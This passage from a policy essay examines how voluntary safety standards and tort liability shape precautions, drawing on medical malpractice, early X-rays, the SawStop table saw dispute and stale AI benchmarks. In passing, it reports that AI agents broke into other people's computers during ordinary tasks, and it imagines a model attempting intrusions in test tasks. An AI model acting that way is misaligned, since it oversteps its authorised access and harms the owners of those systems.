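In the second group, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The rise in deaths was an exception in some versions of the analysis, but most of it came before the rule changed, so the law probably did not cause it. The national standard therefore seems to have raised the quality of the worst care without lowering the best, perhaps because doctors who have already learned a better method have little reason to give it up. *The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access* describes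 a similar pattern in the supply of doctors. Regions with relatively few surgical specialists gained some after the change, and regions with relatively many didn't lose any.

Frakes and Jena also studied caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce what a negligent doctor can expect to pay. They found that the caps had little or no measurable effect on quality. They compare a cap to a smaller speeding fine, and a new standard of care to a new speed limit. If the law requires doctors only to do what other doctors already do, changing the penalty won't much affect how the average doctor practices. Similarly, if courts found AI developers not liable whenever they followed industry custom, larger damages might improve safety less than a standard that specified a test the industry wasn't running.

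Other research is less encouraging. A recent systematic review, cited in the Japanese study of headache cases, found no association between doctors' liability risk and the quality or outcomes of care. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, describe the evidence on liability and patient outcomes as limited. Frakes and Jena could answer that many studies measured how much legal pressure doctors felt but not what the law required them to do. But their draft also cites a 2010 review of product liability, which generally found no convincing evidence that fear of lawsuits made manufacturers more careful. Their answer doesn't work for product liability law, which doesn't defer to custom as malpractice law does, and an AI company is more like a manufacturer than a doctor.

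The malpractice results probably overstate what a voluntary AI standard would do, because the states changed the standard of care itself, while a voluntary standard is only evidence of it. Doctors in the weaker states could also copy methods that worked elsewhere, but developers facing a new kind of AI risk may have no proven method to copy.

The state safe harbors for cybersecurity may offer a closer comparison. States adopted them in different years, so researchers can compare states much as Frakes did. But security is harder to measure than hospital deaths. A company that improves its monitoring may discover more breaches, which would make the law look like a failure.

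### Surgeons and the X-ray

X-rays are a less conclusive example. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895. Hurwitz and Lu, relying on a 1998 article by Tal Golan, report that most doctors at first thought the technology "more an interesting toy than a weapon of value in medicine". Courts accepted it sooner, apparently even before the 1897 rulings that Golan cites. Legal History Blog (2013) describes a paper about *Smith v. Grant*, an 1896 malpractice case in which a patient successfully used X-ray evidence against a physician.

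Once patients could bring X-rays to court, surgeons had a reason to take their own. A passage quoted by Golan advised the surgeon to use X-rays in difficult cases, even if "chiefly with the view to his own protection". *Errors Caused by the False Interpretation of the Röntgen Rays* left it to lawyers to decide whether a court could censure a surgeon for not using them in a suitable case. Hurwitz and Lu conclude that X-rays soon became standard practice, if only because they were such powerful evidence.

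Hospital records show slower adoption. Howell (2016), in *Early Clinical Use of the X-Ray*, sampled 400 patient records from each of several years at the Pennsylvania Hospital, which had bought a machine in 1897. The share of patients with fractures who had an X-ray was 8.7% in 1900, 50% in 1909 and 100% in 1920. The samples contained few fractures, so the true figure for 1900 could be anywhere from 1% to 28%, but the share clearly rose over the period.

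Howell's explanation is organizational and doesn't involve lawsuits. In 1912 the hospital put David Bowen in charge of the machine, and he made a career of it, with his own department and a share of the fees from paying patients. The hospital also introduced standard forms for test results, on which a blank space made a missing test obvious. Fear of lawsuits may have played a part too, but we can't tell from these records how large a part.

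In the early years, patients waited an average of 10 to 12 days after admission for an X-ray, which fits both accounts. Howell infers that doctors had already chosen the treatment and only wanted to see what the fracture looked like. But a surgeon who wanted a picture for his own protection might have waited just as long, because it could help him in court even if it came too late to guide the initial treatment.

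White (1900), in *Report of the Committee of the American Surgical Association*, concluded that the advantages of X-rays did not yet justify teaching surgeons to X-ray every fracture, and the association adopted this view unanimously. He advised using X-rays when a diagnosis was uncertain, but warned that even a competent operator's plate could miss a fracture or appear to show one that didn't exist. This advice was reasonable at the time, but it would also have helped a surgeon whose patient sued him for not taking an X-ray. A document can speed up a practice only if it recommends it, and a cautious committee may recommend waiting.

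Surgeons also had reason to fear X-rays, because jurors tended to think that "seeing is believing", as *The X Ray in the Law Courts* (1900) put it. *Legal Phase of X-Rays* (1915) summarizes an article by N. C. Morse, who pointed out that a picture could show considerable deformity in a patient who had recovered well. A surgeon who took an X-ray might therefore create evidence against himself, a risk he could avoid by not taking one.

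AI developers have a similar reason to keep quiet. The Raine family's complaint uses OpenAI's published rules for its models as evidence against the company, and another developer's lawyers might respond by recommending vaguer published rules. X-rays spread despite this problem because surgeons needed the pictures to treat people, whereas a developer can run a safety test without publishing anything about it. The California and New York disclosure laws limit how much developers can withhold, but a developer that must keep its published promises has a reason to promise less.

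### What insurers and customers can check

Insurers could put pressure on companies without waiting for a verdict, by charging more to a company that ignores a standard or refusing to cover it. Kierans and colleagues describe research by Decker and Rauhut on nuclear security, which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not just by whether they meet the legal minimum. Their work with judges, lawyers and insurers also indicated that good records of risk management can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and financing easier to get. This is evidence of what insurers reward, but it doesn't show whether those rewards reduced accidents.

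Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Frakes and Jena note that a doctor's malpractice premiums typically don't depend on that doctor's own record of claims, so a careless doctor may pay no more than a careful one. Liability then discourages carelessness mostly through the stress of being sued and the damage to the doctor's reputation. An AI insurer would have more influence if it tied the price of coverage to the tests a developer ran. Suppose a developer pays $5 million a year for coverage and the insurer offers 10% off for running a test that costs $400,000. The discount is worth $500,000, so running the test saves the developer $100,000, whatever it thinks of its chances in court.

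To offer the right discount, the insurer has to know how much the test reduces claims. Fire insurers can consult long records of fires, but AI insurers have much less data. Hurwitz and Lu say that AI does not yet have a mature set of insurers or certifiers. Without a record of losses, an insurer may reward whatever is easiest to see, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A certificate based on technical tests, like AIUC-1, would give the insurer more information.

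Business customers have the same difficulty when they choose an AI supplier. They can ask for a certificate in a contract, but few can judge whether the tests behind it were any good. Suppliers may respond by improving their documents instead of their products. Critical safety problems persisted beneath formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, according to research by Juraku and Sugawara that Kierans and colleagues cite.

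The law can worsen this problem by giving records more weight than the work they describe. In *Martin Iron Works*, missing records were enough for a violation even though the employer had done the inspections. In response to such cases, a company may put more effort into its forms than its inspections.

Kierans and colleagues nevertheless want more documentation, and point to aviation as a field where it works. The DO-178C standard requires developers of aircraft software to keep records that trace the software through its whole life cycle and that regulators can audit. Kierans and colleagues argue that this helped innovation by making liability more predictable. The audits probably keep the records accurate, because an auditor can compare them with the software. For AI, a statement that a company "has a process for testing dangerous capabilities" gives an auditor very little to check. If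 the company reports that a named version of its model tried to break into another computer in 3 out of 50 tasks, and keeps the tasks, an auditor can rerun them.

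## How legal weight could freeze safety practice

Legal weight gives a company that falls short of a standard a reason to catch up, but a company that already meets the standard may have no reason to go further. A developer that replaces a listed test with a better one may look careless after an accident. The companies that help write a standard may also keep out methods that would hurt sales of their own products.

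### When meeting the standard is enough

Suppose an AI developer has run every test in a recognized standard. One further test would cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of expected harm to other people. If the developer has to pay for all the harm it could reasonably have prevented, running the test saves it a net $2 million, so it runs the test. If a full safe harbor shields every developer that met the standard from liability, the test costs the developer $1 million and saves it nothing, so it skips the test and society is $2 million worse off.

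Ordinary liability doesn't guarantee that the developer will run the test, since it does so only if it expects to pay for more than a third of the harm. A full safe harbor cuts the developer's share to zero. Connecticut's cybersecurity law removes only punitive damages, so a business that follows a framework there still has a reason to do more.

A ceiling may still do more good than harm at first, if it persuades careless companies to adopt the standard. In a hypothetical industry of ten developers under ordinary liability, four run both the standard tests and the further test, and six run neither. For each developer, the standard tests are worth $4 million after costs and the further test is worth $2 million, so the total benefit is 4 × $6 million = $24 million. With a safe harbor, all ten run the standard tests and none runs the further test, for a total benefit of $40 million.

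But researchers keep inventing tests while the standard stays the same. Once the tests missing from the standard are worth more than $6 million per developer, the four careful companies would do more good under ordinary liability than all ten do under the safe harbor. A safe harbor can therefore do more good than ordinary liability in the year a legislature passes it, but less a few years later.

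Companies sometimes far exceed a legal minimum, as Toyota did with the weak seat standard in *Reavis*. Customers and employees may push them to do so, though probably less strongly in AI testing.

A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded AI developers that complied with third-party standards. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes the bill and warns that too much emphasis on procedure could lead to "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer. A full shield would give companies more reason to do this if they could earn it with paperwork alone.

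### When the better method is riskier

A company may also avoid a better method because it is unusual. Parchomovsky and Stein argue in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that courts judge defendants by custom and conventional technology, which puts innovators at a disadvantage and favors people who copy what already exists.

In one hypothetical, a doctor named Jane invents a new way to stabilize the heads of patients with back injuries from car accidents. Her method permanently damages the spines of 2% of patients, while the customary treatment costs the same and injures 5%.

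Suppose a customary treatment injures 50 of every 1,000 patients, and each injury causes a $1 million loss. Doctors who use it may owe nothing because they followed custom. Jane, another doctor, treats 1,000 patients with a different method that injures 20. If all 20 win their lawsuits, she owes $20 million, even though she spared 30 people from injury. Other doctors will notice and may keep using the old treatment.

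Parchomovsky and Stein think the same pressure steers inventors towards small improvements on conventional methods. It may also leave finished inventions unused, since liability usually begins only when an invention reaches the public. They expect a large enough improvement to appear despite this pressure, and they don't claim that tort law stops all innovation.

Parchomovsky and Stein's argument works best in medicine, where custom largely settles whether a doctor was careful. Even there, the law protects doctors who follow a respectable minority school, though an inventor may be the only person using her method. In other fields, courts have been free to reject custom as the standard of care since Hand's tugboat decision, so an industrial inventor could show the jury the two injury rates. Parchomovsky and Stein answer that she still has to overcome a presumption against her. Judges in some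 states may also exclude her expert's testimony if it falls outside the scientific consensus.

Causation might protect Jane, depending on whom her method injures. If it spares three of every five patients whom the old treatment would have injured, and harms nobody else, then every patient she injures would have suffered the same injury anyway and should lose a suit against her. But causation barely helps her if the two methods injure different people at random, because 95% of her injured patients would have been fine under the old treatment.

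*Torts v. Technology* (2016) takes a more favorable view of American tort law, arguing that it accommodates disruptive innovation by sparing firms potentially ruinous liability for risks that nobody could have known about. This helps a company whose product turns out to have a hidden danger, but not Jane, who knows that her method will injure 2% of her patients.

The malpractice research by Frakes and Jena is better evidence against the pessimistic view that legal weight would freeze practice, because a national standard did not seem to lower the quality of care in the states where it was best. However, doctors in those states were probably using established methods rather than new ones.

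AI testing has an advantage over Jane's operating room, because a developer can usually run both the old test and the new one. An outdated standard then mostly wastes time and money. If the old test takes 300 hours of staff time and the release date is fixed, staff have 300 fewer hours for the better test. The problem is more serious when a developer can't use both the old safeguard and the new one. For example, a standard could require chatbots to refuse all discussion of suicide. If researchers later found that a supportive conversation was safer, a developer that followed their advice would violate the standard.

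### The table saw brake

The people who know most about a product often work for the companies that sell it, so standards committees need them. Hurwitz and Lu note that standards can encourage competition but also hamper technologies that don't conform to them. A long dispute about table saws shows how hard it can be to tell whether a committee is protecting its members or making a reasonable decision.

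In 1999 Stephen Gass developed SawStop, a brake that detects when a spinning saw blade touches flesh and stops it within milliseconds, so the user usually gets a nick instead of losing a finger. Gass began offering the technology to the major manufacturers in 2000, for a royalty of about 8% of the wholesale price, but reached no deal. In December 2002 he asked UL to require such a brake on all table saws. UL's panel for electric tools rejected the proposal, and in 2004 his company began selling its own saws.

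*SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (Agee, Wynn and Wilkinson, 2015) concerned SawStop's antitrust complaint against the manufacturers. According to the complaint, the manufacturers met in October 2001 and agreed that either all of them would adopt the brake or none would. If one saw had the brake, people injured by other saws could ask why theirs did not, but as long as no saw had it, manufacturers could keep arguing that it wasn't viable. SawStop also alleged that the manufacturers controlled the UL panel and voted as a bloc.

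The Fourth Circuit dismissed the claims about standards because SawStop had not plausibly alleged a conspiracy to manipulate them, but it let the boycott claim continue. The manufacturers won on that claim too, and Agee and Wynn affirmed the judgment in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated*. SawStop never proved a conspiracy, but the manufacturers could have had the same incentive without one, because a company that put the brake on one model would have given evidence to everyone injured by its other models.

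### Osorio's $179 saw

In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, who installed hardwood floors, was cutting wood on a $179 Ryobi saw when his hand slipped into the blade. He was not using the blade guard. He sued Ryobi, and Gass testified as his expert that the brake would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. Ryobi argued that the brake would make a small portable saw heavier and more expensive, and that wet wood could trigger the brake. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million.

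Writing for the First Circuit in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, Torruella (2011) affirmed the verdict. Under Massachusetts law, the jury could balance the brake's cost and weight against the danger, even though no major manufacturer had adopted the brake. Torruella also quoted an earlier Massachusetts decision that lets a lawyer argue that industry standards "can and should be more stringent". His opinion doesn't discuss UL's table saw standard, but under this rule, meeting that standard would not have been a complete defense.

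Law360's *An Unreasonable Example Of Reasonable Alternative Design* (2011) asks whether an inventor can create a market for his product through expert testimony. The worry is reasonable, because a verdict against Ryobi was good for Gass's business. But Ryobi's lawyers could cross-examine him about that and about the brake's weaknesses.

In 2015 Bosch introduced a portable saw with its own flesh-detecting system, which lawsuits like Osorio's may have encouraged it to develop. SawStop complained that the saw infringed its patents, and in January 2017 a federal trade agency barred Bosch from importing it, which took it off the American market.

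### The UL votes and the federal rule

UL put the idea to its panel again in 2015 and 2016. The proposals required that a probe representing a finger, moving towards the blade at one meter per second, be cut no deeper than 4 millimeters, which is roughly the border between a simple cut and a complex one. They did not require SawStop's design. Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) supported both proposals, but both failed.

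The manufacturers' trade group, the Power Tool Institute, gives an innocent explanation. According to its *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*, UL requires owners of essential patents to license them on fair terms, and in 2014 SawStop would not tell UL which of its patents were essential. A panel could reasonably refuse to make everyone dependent on one company. In 2017 UL published the test method separately, so anyone could test a saw's brake even though the standard didn't require one.

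Since 2010, UL's table saw standard has required a better blade guard. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that emergency departments treated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend in between. One reason is that many people take the guard off. The trade group replies that old saws stay in use for decades, and that saws with the new guard injure people much less often. Both could be partly right, because a guard can reduce the risk on new saws and still leave thousands of injuries a year.

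Gass had petitioned CPSC for a mandatory rule in April 2003. Torts Today (2011) reports that the agency voted 5–0 to begin rulemaking on October 5, 2011, the day the First Circuit ruled for Osorio. CPSC proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised version in 2023, with a maximum cut of 3.5 millimeters. Before it could issue a final rule, it had to find that the voluntary standard was unlikely to reduce the risk adequately or that manufacturers were unlikely to comply with it. Almost any voluntary standard that companies follow therefore gives them an argument against a stricter mandatory one.

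CPSC estimated net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. The trade group cites an outside review that found a net *loss* of $388 million. A rough calculation shows why they disagree:

| | CPSC's figures | Trade group's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Injury costs per saw over 7.5 years | About $2,900 | About $1,500 at most |
| Increase in the price of a small saw | $285 to $700 | $900 to $1,000 |
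| Replacement brakes and blades over 7.5 years | Not included here | At least $1,100 |

The first row is CPSC's estimate of $3.91 billion a year divided by 10 million saws, then multiplied by the average life of a small saw. A brake that prevented most of these injuries would easily be worth the higher price on CPSC's figures, but not on the trade group's. The average also combines saws that differ greatly, from a contractor's saw that runs all day to one used twice a year.

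Commissioner Peter Feldman voted against the 2023 proposal, warning of a "harmful monopoly" in a statement attached to the minutes (CPSC, 2023). Gass had more than 100 patents on the technology by 2016, and the trade group says some may cover any system that reacts quickly enough. If so, even a performance standard could in effect require SawStop's technology. SawStop offered to open one important patent to the public if the rule took effect, but had made no such commitment about the others.

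Feldman later became acting chairman, and the agency dropped the proposal in August 2025. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) called it and several others costly and anti-competitive. The Federal Register (2025) published the formal withdrawal that September, so any future attempt must start with a new proposal. Feldman was still acting chairman in September 2026, when CPSC (2026) announced that it had cut more rules it considered obsolete. More than 23 years after Gass's petition, neither UL nor the federal government requires a flesh-detecting brake.

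AI developers and testing companies could have similar conflicts of interest. If six developers write a common list of tests, each has a reason to prefer tests that its own models pass. A company that sells a particular test has a reason to demand that the list include it.

### A committee used against a competitor

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a company that misused a standards committee to hurt a rival. The company, McDonnell & Miller, dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer with a device that included a time delay.

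A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of its boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay was acceptable. ASME passed the letter to the same chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply suggested that a delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

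The letter was powerful because 46 states had adopted parts of the boiler code. The US Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable under antitrust law because the volunteers had appeared to act with its authority, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or profited from it. The majority thought that liability would encourage standards bodies to supervise their volunteers better.

Six years later, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, the Supreme Court considered a dispute over plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel companies had recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against allowing the pipes in its electrical code. The proposal to allow them lost by four votes. The Court denied antitrust immunity to the steel company that was sued.

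Antitrust law is therefore a reasonable defense against a rigged letter or a packed meeting. It does much less about committee members who honestly prefer the designs they already make. It also protects mainly competitors, so a person who lost a finger because of a weak standard would need a different legal claim.

### Suing the standards body

Injured people have sometimes sued the organization that wrote the standard, with mixed results. In *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990), a man was injured diving into a home swimming pool built to a trade association's standards. Alabama's highest court held that the association owed a duty of care to people who used such pools. A New Jersey trial court had ruled the opposite way about the same association in *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), because the standards were voluntary and the association did not control the companies that used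 them.

*Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996) is more relevant to outdated standards. William Snyder was infected with HIV by a blood transfusion in 1984, before a test for the virus was available. Blood banks could have used a hepatitis test to screen out many high-risk donors, but the association had opposed requiring it. A jury found the association 30% responsible. New Jersey's highest court upheld the verdict, emphasizing how much influence the association had over the blood banks it inspected and accredited. In *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999), a California appeals court held that the association owed no duty to a child infected in a similar way.

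The New Jersey rule gives a standards body a reason to update a standard when evidence of danger appears. But the body can also avoid liability by publishing nothing, or by making its advice so vague that nobody can blame an injury on it. Either response would leave companies and juries with less guidance. Many standards bodies depend on volunteers and have little money to pay damages.

Liability seems most reasonable when an organization inspects and accredits companies, as the blood bank association did, and resists a precaution despite serious evidence of danger. But a lawsuit blaming NIST for leaving a test out of the AI RMF would almost certainly fail, because federal law bars most negligence claims over an agency's policy choices.

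### How quickly AI tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. It measures capability, not safety, but coding skill is a rough guide to what a model could do in a cyberattack. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first flaw makes a model look more capable than it is, and the second makes it look less capable.

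The benchmark had lasted about 18 months. Suppose that on the day it came out, an ISO committee had started work on a standard requiring it. By default, the votes and comment round take 38 weeks, so even if the experts had written the text instantly, the standard would have appeared in about May 2025, with nine months of useful life left. At the slowest pace ISO normally allows, the project could have reached the final-draft stage in August 2027, a year and a half after OpenAI gave up on the benchmark.

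NIST is already revising the AI RMF, but it had allowed about five years for the framework's first formal review, more than three times as long as the benchmark lasted. A delay would do less damage to the AI RMF than to a list of tests, because the framework doesn't name specific benchmarks.

A fixed list of tests written in late 2024 would probably have included the coding test SWE-bench Verified, multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and attempts to trick a chatbot into giving harmful instructions. A developer following that list today would still be running SWE-bench Verified, which its author has abandoned. The list might not include a test of whether an AI agent breaks into other people's computers while doing an ordinary task, although several companies reported such break-ins in 2026. Under a full safe harbor, a developer could skip that test and keep its legal protection.

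Numerical limits also become outdated. If the list had required extra safeguards for any model that solved at least half of the 500 problems, it would have singled out the strongest models in 2024. Today it would cover nearly every leading model, so it would no longer help anyone decide which ones needed the most attention. Some tests stay useful for longer. For example, checking whether a test network is connected to the internet will be useful for as long as developers use test networks.

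### Keeping a standard from becoming a ceiling

Lawmakers have several ways to reduce the risk of freezing, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process standard | It names no tests, so it ages slowly | Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company met it |
| Expiry date | Legal protection ends unless someone renews the standard | Careful companies can lose protection because a committee was late |
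| Presumption that new knowledge rebuts | Plaintiffs can show that the standard had fallen behind | Less certainty and more expert testimony |
| Regulator's power to update | An agency can change the tests without a new statute | The agency may be slow or may change its mind |

A process standard can tell a developer to look for new risks and replace tests that no longer work. That advice will still be good in ten years. But if the standard doesn't specify which tests to use, a developer could follow it and still choose poor ones. If the law treats following the process as a complete defense, that developer could avoid liability.

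If a standard has an expiry date, the important choice is how long it stays in force. An ISO Publicly Available Specification can last up to six years, which is four times as long as SWE-bench Verified lasted. Two years would suit a list of AI tests better, but the committee would have to begin each edition almost as soon as it finished the last. A busy committee might also renew the old list without checking it. One way to prevent this is to require it to publish evidence that each test still finds problems.

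A rebuttable presumption can protect a company that followed the standard unless the plaintiff proves that the standard had become inadequate by the time the company released its model. Solomon suggests related presumptive rules for negligence law in general, which would defer to statutes, regulations, custom and the market. In the $1 million test example, suppose every victim sues, and wins if the presumption fails. The developer would run the test if it thought plaintiffs had more than a one-in-three chance of rebutting the presumption.

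The drafters would have to specify whose knowledge counts. If only a company's private knowledge can rebut the presumption, the company has a reason not to investigate, as in *Baker*. Counting published research as well reduces that problem, but the company must then keep up with a very large literature, and experts will argue about which papers were convincing at the time.

In principle, regulators can react faster than legislatures. Ohio's cybersecurity law saves even more time by automatically adopting new versions of the frameworks it lists, but this gives some of the legislature's power to private committees, which courts in some states do not allow. An agency that makes its own decisions avoids that problem, but the table saw rule shows how long an agency can take and how easily new leadership can abandon the work.

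The best compromise for AI tests is probably a two-year presumption of reasonable care that published evidence can rebut. A developer that ran the listed tests would start with an advantage in court but would still have a reason to read about new dangers. Insurers and small companies might dislike the uncertainty, though they would face more if a jury had no standard to apply. A full safe harbor would reduce the uncertainty, but partly at the expense of people injured by the companies' products.
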